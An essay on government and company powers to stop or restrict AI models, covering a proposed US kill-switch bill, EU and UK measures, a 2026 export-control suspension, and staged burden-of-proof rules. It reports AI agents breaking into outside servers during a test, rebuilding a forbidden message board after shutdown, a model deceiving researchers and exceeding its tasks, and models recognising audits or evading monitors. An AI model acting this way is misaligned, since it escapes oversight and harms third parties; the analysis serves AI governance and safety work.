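Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in January.

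### Would the bill have covered the OpenAI incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to that incident. But the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and a week before OpenAI's investigators traced it to their own agents, so the drafters could not have had the incident in mind.

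The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not be a covered incident. All four kinds must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of the test because the agents were looking for the answers.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, so the government could reasonably reply that the test ended when the model got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" separately, so a court could accept OpenAI's reading.

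A second difficulty is that the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The research model at the centre of the incident was not for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was for sale, but if "technology" means the individual model, only its 2025 revenue counts. Any model would then be exempt in its first calendar year, when people know least about it. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and technology.

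The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it and would test less if every result could lead to a shutdown. But OpenAI's clearest warnings, in May and June, came from agents in training and tests. An exclusion limited to behaviour that stays inside the controlled environment would protect honest testing and still allow a shutdown if an agent escaped.

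Even if the incident counted, the Secretary might have heard about it too late. Developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. If OpenAI learned of the break-in on July 20, it could have reported it as late as August 4, after it had already shut the models down.

### Proposals in the Senate, California and Britain

Senators have discussed a different power: stopping a model before its release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. If the bill covers only new releases, it would do little about a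 model that begins to look dangerous after a year in use.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, giving a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works. The order does not give anyone the power to use such a switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that the kill switch idea was in a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

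The regular checks improve on the House bill, which requires a shutdown capability but tests it only after an emergency order. The failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September is a good reason to want them. The California agency also had to consider making developers report loss-of-control incidents, including the kind that had recently come to light. Federal legislation might override a state requirement, though. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would, as introduced, stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would let stricter state laws stand.

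Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to a cybersecurity bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let a minister order an AI system or a whole data centre to be shut down in an emergency. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

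This standard is clearer than the American bill's and better suited to an emergency. Some security or operational failure must already have happened, but the catastrophe only has to be reasonably likely. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to rehearse shutdowns. Before restarting, they would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another, which shifts part of the burden to the operator once the shutdown has begun.

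The amendment is weaker on appeals. It expressly lets companies ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, when the government enforces the new duties by closing premises or turning off systems. It does not provide the same right to challenge the original shutdown order, although a company could presumably seek ordinary judicial review. Ministers would have to write regulations before they had any of these powers.

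The Commons debated the amendment on June 16 together with many others. The British government rejected the idea in September. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report.

This is a good argument about misuse, because a hacker abroad could attack a British hospital with a model that British users cannot reach. It is less convincing when the danger comes from a system the hospital itself uses, since switching off that system would protect its patients whatever happens in other countries. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October the government instead proposed its own amendment, to help it find out how AI-related cyber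 incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the amendment as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such inspections could supply the evidence needed for a shutdown order, but someone would still need the power to issue one.

| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What permits a stop | What officials must show | Can the stop come before a court reviews it? |
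|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 (systems) | In force; high-risk duties postponed | A risky system breaks the Act's rules, or a high-risk system is dangerous although it complies | The breach, or for a compliant high-risk system the danger | Yes, normally after the company has had time to correct the problem |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (models) | In force since August; apparently unused | A stop is "necessary and appropriate" | Probably a substantiated concern about systemic risk | Yes |
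| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | That it occurred; no standard of proof | Yes |
| British amendment NC12 | Government opposed | A compromised network poses a catastrophic risk | Reasonable grounds to believe this | Yes |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more capable cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

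The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on export control law, which lets the government restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

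Export law places very few demands on the government. Such licence requirements normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, including the rules on hearings and court review. If the directive rested on the 2018 law, the government did not have to meet any of the standards of proof that apply to a drug or a reactor. A company could still challenge the order as unconstitutional, but the models would stay off during the case.

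Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the main account of what the government disclosed. The government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. The company had received only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. The demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

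Anthropic obeyed but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It argued that narrow jailbreaks can get past every developer's safeguards, so recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

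If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, it was weak. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that Fable 5's safeguards were seriously flawed, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak in 95 percent of models with seriously flawed safeguards and 80 percent of models with sound ones. Finding one would raise the chance of a serious flaw only to about 12 percent.

Anthropic believed, but did not know, that the report it assessed was the government's reason, and it had a strong commercial interest in the conclusion. The government may have known more than it disclosed. It could not describe a working jailbreak publicly without teaching people to use it, although that does not explain why it gave the company so little information privately. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep Mythos 5's hacking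 abilities from the public, so officials had reason to worry about any weakness in them. Lieu's office agreed with the government about the danger, describing those abilities as so advanced that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day, 19 days after the directive. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models. These terms cover future conduct and did not require Anthropic to show that it had closed the jailbreak, so they do not indicate whether the original concern was justified or whether officials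 had changed their minds about it.

The suspension is a poor precedent for halting a misaligned model. The government feared that people would misuse the models, and nobody alleged that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was pursuing aims of its own. Keeping a hacking tool from foreigners makes some sense if the fear is foreign hackers, but the same restriction makes no sense for a misaligned model, which is no safer when Americans use it. The evidence that Mythos 5 might be misaligned came from AISI's test in July, after the model had returned.

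A future order under export law may not stop a model completely. The June directive had that effect only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order and keep serving its American customers.

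Lieu's office also presents the Kill Switch Act as a response to the Fable 5 episode, but the bill would probably not have authorised the suspension. A jailbreak that has done no harm is not a covered incident, because the user bypassed the safeguards and the model did not pursue a goal of its own. Fable 5 was also three days old, so it had no revenue from the year before.

The harm extended to other countries. In the June 16 debate on the British cybersecurity bill, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign users as a reason for Britain to depend less on American technology. An American official weighing the harm a stop would cause has little reason to count what British users lose.

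### How two courts treated the Pentagon's designations

Anthropic did go to court over another dispute, and the results show how unpredictable judicial review can be when the government cites national security. The company had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon issued two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, under different laws.

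In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of them unconstitutional because the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2-1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

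The California court examined the government's motive, while the appeals court's majority accepted the government's judgement about security. The designations were not shutdown orders, so neither ruling directly settles how a court would treat one. But the reasoning the appeals court accepted would apply to almost any developer, since all of them can change their models. If courts reviewed a shutdown order in the same way, the government could win without showing much about the particular model. If they looked first at motive, as the California court did, a government that had recently quarrelled with a developer might struggle to stop even a dangerous model.

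## Who should prove what when misalignment is suspected

Even a government with clear power to stop an AI model needs a rule for cases in which nobody knows whether the model is misaligned. The rule could require the regulator to prove danger, as most safety law does for products already in use. It could require the developer to prove safety for as long as the model is available, as American law does for pesticides. Or the burden could move in stages. After a credible sign of misalignment, the developer would have to produce evidence. If doubt remained, the regulator would temporarily restrict the model, and the developer would then have to justify a full return to service.

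### Restriction or withdrawal

In a hypothetical case, companies use a model to write code and run their computer networks. One of its agents finds a password and uses it to enter a system outside its task. If the model is misaligned, it will do $5 billion of harm before anyone can prove it. The developer could restrict the model by cutting its agents off from outside systems, which would cost $10 million and avoid 80 percent of the harm. Withdrawing the model would cost $500 million and avoid all the harm.

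A stop is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds the cost of the stop divided by the harm it would avoid if the danger is real. The restriction costs $10 million and would avoid $4 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile above 0.25 percent. Withdrawal costs $500 million and would avoid $5 billion, so it is better than doing nothing above 10 percent. It is better than the restriction only above 49 percent, because it costs $490 million more and would avoid only another $1 billion of harm.

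| Chance of misalignment | Average cost of doing nothing | Average cost of restricting | Average cost of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $5 million | $11 million | $500 million |
| 1 percent | $50 million | $20 million | $500 million |
| 10 percent | $500 million | $110 million | $500 million |
| 30 percent | $1.5 billion | $310 million | $500 million |
| 60 percent | $3 billion | $610 million | $500 million |

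A regulator who can only withdraw the model or leave it alone will often cause far higher costs than necessary. At a 10 percent chance of misalignment, either choice costs $500 million on average, more than four times as much as restricting the model.

These figures assume that the restriction works. If a misaligned model could get around it, so that the restriction prevented only 20 percent of the harm, withdrawal would be better than restriction above about 12 percent. OpenAI's agents built a new message board soon after the company shut down the first, so a regulator should ask for evidence that a restriction will hold.

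### If the regulator must prove danger

If the regulator has to show that misalignment is more likely than not, the model runs without restrictions even when the chance of misalignment is 40 percent. At that probability, the expected cost of letting it run is $2 billion, while restricting it would cost $410 million.

A lower standard of proof would help, but only if the regulator had the logs it needed to estimate the chance.

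In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reject this rule for the most powerful models. They write that nobody can treat such systems as "safe unless proven unsafe", because testers can easily miss problems and governments may not acquire the necessary expertise quickly enough.

The rule does protect developers from orders based on thin evidence, a risk the Fable 5 suspension showed to be real. It also helps in the many cases where signs of misalignment turn out to be harmless, because a regulator would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a configuration error, before it could prove danger.

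### If the developer must prove safety throughout

Bengio and colleagues want developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, using a safety case with falsifiable claims. Governments would set the limits, have experts and outside auditors check the case, test models themselves, and hold developers liable for claims that turned out to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become could still accept this rule, since less capable systems are easier to show to be safe.

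In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) develop the idea by proposing that the regulator set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI. Developers would support their case with evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. They would also have to show good security, a workplace that takes safety concerns seriously, and emergency plans.

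One of the tests they describe is well suited to misalignment. The developer receives a set of models that all behave identically in the test. Some generally follow instructions, while others do so only when they infer that an evaluator is paying attention. The developer must work out which are which using only the models' internal workings. The result would help estimate how likely the developer is to detect the kind of model that ordinary tests miss, though deliberately trained examples may be easier to spot than a model that became deceptive by accident.

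The limit of 1 in 100,000 is harder to use. Wasil and colleagues do not say what period it covers, and no known test could establish so low a probability for an event that has never happened. At that probability, a $10 million restriction is worthwhile only if it would avoid at least $1 trillion of harm. A widespread loss of control could easily cause that much harm, but a model that misuses passwords probably would not.

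Both papers deal mainly with decisions to build or release a model, and less with a model that passed and later looks suspicious. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to halt deployment until adequate protections exist, and Wasil and colleagues want emergency plans that let governments stop dangerous work or let companies withdraw access.

This burden can lead officials to withdraw models too readily if they apply it strictly to models in use. If the developer had to give clear and convincing proof of safety, which the earlier examples put at 75 percent, officials would have to withdraw the model in the invented case at a 25 percent chance of misalignment. At that probability, withdrawal would cost almost twice as much as a restriction.

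According to *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, AI companies were "semi-seriously" discussing in 2023 a requirement that developers prove their models safe, with outside reviewers checking the arguments. Redwood now thinks it less likely than it once did that companies will produce reliable safety arguments when they deploy catastrophically dangerous models.

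### What developers have promised

Where no law applies, the developer decides how to respond to a warning sign, and most large developers have published a safety framework describing what they would do. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) criticised the early frameworks for assuming that a company may continue until tests reveal danger, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects danger.

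Anthropic's first framework went further than that criticism suggests. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. The person who led the rewrite acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version moves away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

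Biological risk shows why a firm promise was hard to keep. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But the test results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

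When a model can't be shown to be either safe or dangerous, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", the burden of proof decides the outcome. The developer cannot sell the model if it must prove safety, but it can if it may continue until someone proves danger. Anthropic now relies more on published risk reports. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of those reports and must approve the reviewers.

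In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explained that its leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy after an internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the same update, the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure the company had to be that they worked, which in legal terms is a missing standard of proof.

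OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, including a model that nobody can reliably shut down. It says that risk assessment "may" continue after deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its main framework in August 2026 because its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI released the model in September after strengthening its protections against harmful hacking, whether from misuse or misalignment. Its *Safety overview* confirms that GPT-6 Astra reached the critical level.

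*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Plans for dealing with a loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

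Low scores for a company's written framework do not prove bad conduct, and OpenAI has paused some of its work though no law required it to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts the pause OpenAI announced in August with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. But an outsider could not have predicted either company's choice from its framework.

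Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that catching a model in an escape attempt might not persuade its developer to withdraw it. The developer may want to keep earning money from the model, or it may believe, perhaps correctly, that its model reduces the danger from other companies' AI. If so, even very strong evidence will not lead to a withdrawal while the developer alone decides.

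### GPT-6.1 Astra and the two bars

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, on evidence that would probably not have forced it to withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

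Two poor test results were enough for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It did not need to establish that the model would harm anyone, because it was deciding whether the model was good enough to sell. If customers had already been using the model, the same results would not have been a covered incident under the proposed Kill Switch Act, which excludes behaviour in tests.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that the bar for withdrawing a model is higher once it is on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, also took part, but OpenAI has apparently not announced that it withdrew it. The comparison is imperfect because the version customers used had protections that the agents in the test lacked.

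Part of this difference is reasonable, because withdrawing a model breaks products that customers have built on it, while cancelling a launch only disappoints them. Suspose cancelling costs $50 million, withdrawing costs $500 million, and either would avoid $5 billion of harm if the model is misaligned. Cancelling is then justified above a 1 percent chance of misalignment, and withdrawing above a 10 percent chance. The gap should reflect the difference in cost, so a developer that cancels a launch at a 1 percent suspicion has no good reason to demand proof before restricting a deployed model if the restriction would cost $10 million.

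Comparing a model with its predecessor also leaves open whether the predecessor was good enough. The comparison shows only that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in two respects than GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using.

### Moving the burden in stages

A staged rule would use the middle option that the other two allocations tend to leave out. A developer could prepare for one by following the advice in *Deployment corrections*, where O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting specific thresholds for action in advance, deciding who has authority to act, and writing the possibility of a restriction into customer contracts. They borrow this approach from cybersecurity teams, which plan their response before an attack.

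But O'Brien and colleagues also list reasons a company might not follow its plan, including lost revenue, legal risk, damage to its reputation and rivals who keep selling. A law could give some of the decisions to outsiders. The table shows one possible way to do this.

| Stage | What starts it | What someone must show | Who judges | Time limit | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A sign on a published list | The regulator: reasonable grounds to believe the sign is real | The regulator's technical staff | 72 hours for the developer to hand over records | If the developer is silent, the restriction begins |
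| Temporary restriction | Doubt remains, or the sign is too serious to wait | The regulator: the chance of misalignment exceeds the threshold for restriction | The regulator, then an independent panel | Five days for the panel to uphold it | If the panel is silent, the restriction lapses |
| Full return | The developer applies | The developer: lifting the restriction would do less expected harm than keeping it would cost | The panel | 14 days to decide | If the developer is silent, the restriction stays; if the panel is silent, a court decides |

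The first trigger is an event, such as an agent entering a system without permission or disabling a monitor. Officials can often confirm such an event within hours, but confirming misalignment may take months. Publishing a list of these events in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that one did not count, as NASA's managers did with foam strikes. The list would need a minimum level of seriousness, because every widely used model sometimes exceeds its instructions in small ways.

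The developer then has to produce logs, the model's written reasoning and records of any similar incidents it knows of. If it misses the deadline, the restriction begins, and the regulator does not have to determine whether the developer is hiding something or protecting trade secrets.

In the invented case, even 72 hours may be too long to wait. If the harm and the cost of a restriction build up evenly over time, the threshold for restricting the model for three days is the same 0.25 percent, and an agent's use of a stolen password probably exceeds it already. The regulator should therefore be able to skip to the second stage after a serious sign. Waiting makes more sense when a restriction is expensive and the event can probably be explained quickly from the logs.

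An independent panel is necessary because the regulator would otherwise review its own order, as the Secretary would under the Kill Switch Act. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders can usually question AI companies, warn them or publish criticism, but cannot stop anything. They also want evidence that a stop has worked in practice or in an independently observed test. The panel could require such a test every year. A test would have shown, before OpenAI needed its automatic stop in September, whether the stop worked.

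Withdrawal remains available if the restriction fails or the evidence of misalignment grows stronger. In the example, withdrawal becomes the better choice when the probability of misalignment reaches 49 percent, just below the "more likely than not" standard. It would therefore be reasonable to require a regulator to prove misalignment by the ordinary civil standard before a full withdrawal, but to require much less proof for a restriction. With different losses, the threshold would not be so close to that standard.

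Redwood Research proposes a stricter response to the most serious signs. If a company finds that a model has seriously tried to escape or sabotage research in normal use, it should disclose this publicly and halt nearly all use of every model of similar or greater capability. Even if the company thought it had found and fixed the cause, it could redeploy a model only if an independent group of AI safety experts believed that doing so was the company's best way to reduce risk. Redwood Research calls this the "bare minimum" for a reasonable company and doubts that companies would do it.

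Such a sign would probably put the chance of misalignment above 49 percent, so the staged rule would also lead to withdrawing the model itself. Halting all similar models would be far more disruptive, but if one developer trained them in similar ways, evidence against one is also evidence against the others.

The events at OpenAI give a rough test of the staged rule. On June 27, 2026, the company's responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using a forbidden message board. If such use had been on the list and OpenAI had reported it at once, the 72 hours would have ended on June 30, eleven days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Someone would have had to describe the message board in writing to an outside official, so the leaders who approved resuming testing might have known about it. However, the agents were working inside the company, so a rule that covered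 only models on sale would not have applied to them.

### If nobody can prove that a model is safe

Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to prove safety, concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If that is still true, a developer may never leave the third stage, which would make the temporary restriction permanent.

The invented case supports this worry. Suppose that, given the logs, the model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. To bring this below 0.25 percent, the developer would need to run a search with about a 98 percent chance of detecting misalignment if it was there, and find nothing. The audit in the earlier example had a 10 percent chance of detecting misalignment, because misaligned models usually recognised the audit.

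A developer can also reduce the harm that a misaligned model could do. Suppose it adds monitoring that would prevent 95 percent of the $5 billion harm, and the restriction would still avoid 80 percent of the rest. The restriction would then avoid only $200 million of harm, so its threshold would rise to 5 percent. If the developer also ran a search with a 60 percent chance of finding misalignment and found nothing, the chance of misalignment would fall from 10 percent to about 4 percent. The monitoring and the search together would justify a full return, but neither would be enough alone.

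The panel would have to check the claim about monitoring as carefully as the claim about alignment, since a capable model may learn to evade a monitor. This route may not be open for models whose worst possible harm is much greater than $5 billion. Some restrictions would then last for years, which is a real drawback of the rule. This is easier to accept when the restriction removes one ability, such as access to outside systems, and customers can still use the rest of the model.

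### Misused triggers

A rival could try to provoke a sign of misalignment, for example by putting a password where an agent would find it and telling the agent to do whatever it takes. The developer's logs would usually show what happened, so the developer would lose up to three days of work to a false report. If every sign led to withdrawal until the developer proved the agent was safe, the same trick could cost $500 million. The law could also require anyone who reports a sign to supply full records, and could penalise fabricated ones.

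Governments are harder to restrain. Under the staged rule, the officials who suspended Fable 5 would have had to identify a specific sign and persuade a panel within five days. But a government could bypass this rule if it could still use export law. The rule protects developers from political orders only if Congress makes it the sole route for domestic safety concerns, and no president is likely to welcome that.

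Officials could also abuse the rule by failing to invoke it. Letting outside evaluators and injured companies report signs of misalignment directly to the panel would reduce that risk. Hugging Face would have had good reason to do so in July if it had known whose agents had attacked it.

### Services that depend on the model

When people depend on a model, withdrawing it can be too costly to justify, however strong the evidence of misalignment. Suppose hospitals use the model to check prescriptions, so a sudden withdrawal would cost $2 billion instead of $500 million. Withdrawal would then be better than doing nothing only if the probability of misalignment were above 40 percent. Even if misalignment were certain, the restriction would be better than withdrawal, because withdrawal would cost $1.99 billion more and avoid only $1 billion more in harm.

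O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange fallback systems for their customers in advance, and in one of their examples a company exempts emergency services from a restriction. Such an exemption works well when the concern is misuse, because a hospital is unlikely to be misusing the model. It is much riskier when the concern is misalignment, because the hospital runs the same suspect model and its patients could be the first harmed. A safer exemption would let the hospital keep using the model only for tasks that a pharmacist checks.

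Dependence is easiest to deal with before it develops. A regulator could require any hospital or power company that relies on a frontier model to show that it can switch to another model or to staff within a set time. An older model from the same developer may be a poor substitute if it has the same fault. These arrangements cost money every year, even if no one ever suspects the model, but they would make withdrawal less disruptive.

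### Developers who stop looking

The staged rule burdens developers when they find signs of misalignment, so it gives them a reason to find fewer. OpenAI's new monitoring system for its most capable training runs uses roughly 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web. A company that left out such monitoring would also save money, and it would receive fewer alerts.

Suppose that reporting a sign leads to a $10 million restriction, and that outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering a sign the developer did not look for. The developer will prefer to look only if being caught would cost it more than $50 million, and the cost of monitoring raises that threshold. Existing penalties are far smaller. Stelling and colleagues report that a California law fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and that it is unclear what counts as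 a violation. Most of the frameworks they examined contained almost no commitments to search for unknown risks.

Larger fines could discourage developers from keeping records, so the law could instead be more lenient with developers that report signs of misalignment. For example, a developer that reported a sign within a day could propose its own restriction, but if a developer concealed a sign, the regulator would immediately impose a restriction of its own design.

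The law would also have to require monitoring, and the regulator could test the monitors by planting known misbehaviour in the logs. The list of signs could include gaps in the required records, much as the EPA can suspend a pesticide because a study is missing. A developer that switched off its monitors would then trigger the first stage.
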